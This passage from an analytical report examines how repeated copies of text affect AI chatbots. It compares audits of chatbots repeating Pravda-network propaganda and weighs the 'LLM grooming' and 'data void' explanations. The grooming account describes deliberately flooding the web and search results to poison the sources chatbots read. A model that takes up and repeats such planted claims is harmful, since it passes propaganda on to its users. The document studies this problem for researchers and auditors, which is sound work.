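Removing copies can also remove evidence. Suppose two visitors independently write "The museum closes at four in January" and a third writes that it closes at five. If each report shifts the odds by a factor of four, as in the earlier museum example, the three reports favor a four o'clock closing by 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A filter that removes one of the two identical sentences as a duplicate leaves one report on each side, and the probability falls to 50 percent.

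Looser filters can also drop a correction, because it often mentions the same people and places as the claim it corrects. A filter that compares names might keep the museum's notice and discard the later email about winter hours.

Software could keep one copy of the text and list every independent source above it. This preserves the evidence, but a model may not use it well. In the controlled tests of repetition bias, naming a second source above a single table had much less influence than repeating the table.

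### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claims about repetition in public chatbots concern Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard also asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories, using three styles of question for each. The chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33 percent of their answers. According to InfoRadar (2025), they debunked the claim in 48 percent of the 450 responses and gave no answer in 18 percent.

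Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately flooding search results and the web pages that AI companies collect, a tactic often called LLM grooming. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested this claim and found little evidence for it. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each question four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 responses, only 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site.

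Alyukov and colleagues' alternative explanation was the data void, a topic on which search finds little reliable information. Three of their questions were about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 responses to these cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, a claim the researchers had found only in pro-Kremlin sources.

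Two later audits also used different questions. In *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) counted citations of Russian state sources in five languages. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025.

| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Responses | Main result |
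|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 15 false stories, each asked in three styles | 450 | 33% repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | 4 | 15 questions in five languages | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state source |
| NPR | 6 | 15 false stories, each asked in two ways | 180 | About 75% debunked the false story |

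The gap between 33 and 5 percent has several possible causes. One is that NewsGuard tested more chatbots, including some that often do badly. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's general audit of news claims later in 2025, Inflection's chatbot gave false information in 57 percent of its responses and Perplexity's in 47 percent, compared with 17 percent for Gemini. The Harvard study did not include Inflection's or Perplexity's chatbot.

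Wording probably matters too. A chatbot can easily answer no to a yes-or-no question, whereas "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", one of NPR's questions, presupposes a false claim. Maristany de las Casas found that chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11 percent of responses to neutral questions, 18 percent of responses to biased questions, and 24 percent of responses to demands for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, but these differences show how much a result can depend on the questions.

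Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. But they took five of their own 13 questions from NewsGuard's report and ran them about six weeks after it appeared, and they don't discuss the possibility that developers had corrected those answers in the meantime. Companies do respond to such reports. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. The 416 responses in Alyukov and colleagues' study are also repeated answers to just 13 questions, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

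### Newer audits

Chatbots did much better in NPR's July 2026 test than in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, but the two used different stories, questions and scoring. NPR also tested only the six most widely used chatbots in the United States, which excludes Inflection's and Perplexity's. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false news claims of all kinds and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. The rate was 35 percent in August 2025 and 18 percent in August 2024, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

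Axios reports that chatbots often declined to answer questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered every one in 2025. A chatbot that stops declining will give more false answers even if the web stays the same, so the rise from 18 to 35 percent doesn't necessarily mean there was more propaganda online.

### Whether repetition caused the false answers

The data-void and flooding explanations are less opposed than the dispute suggests. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, agrees that chatbots do well on heavily reported events, such as the massacre in Bucha, and worse on obscure ones, but argues that the main problem is how widely a false story has spread. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda but repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites.

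That shows that blocking one group of sites doesn't remove a story, but not that the number of copies matters. If search finds ten copies of a false story and no reliable article, the model might have given the same answer after reading only one copy. The number could matter more when reliable articles exist, since extra copies might push those articles out of the search results or outweigh them in the context.

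According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. We would expect this if both explanations were partly right. To separate them, researchers would have to compare stories with equal reliable coverage but different numbers of copies.

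Even then, the auditors would need to know what the model had received. The 3.6 million Pravda articles could affect an answer through training or through a search made when the question is asked, and only a search puts copies in the context. A list of citations doesn't show which happened. In the Harvard study, Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5 percent of its responses, but never cited Pravda. A company with access to its own search logs could remove the extra copies for a random sample of questions and compare the answers. The auditors couldn't do this from outside, so their audits are weak evidence that repetition causes false answers.

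The audits also measure truth rather than faithfulness, so a chatbot that finds only a Pravda article and repeats it faithfully still fails. About ten responses in the Harvard study presented Pravda's claims as one side of "conflicting reports". These responses acknowledged a disagreement, as a faithful answer should, but didn't tell readers that one side was a propaganda site.

NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. This leaves room for improvement in a widely used product, but the figure doesn't show whether repeating the sources would help.

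NPR's article also includes advice from Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, that amounts to re-presentation. He recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, and says the second answer is usually better. This is one experienced user's impression, and the second request may also trigger a new search or make the model more critical. A proper test would compare this request with simply asking for another answer.
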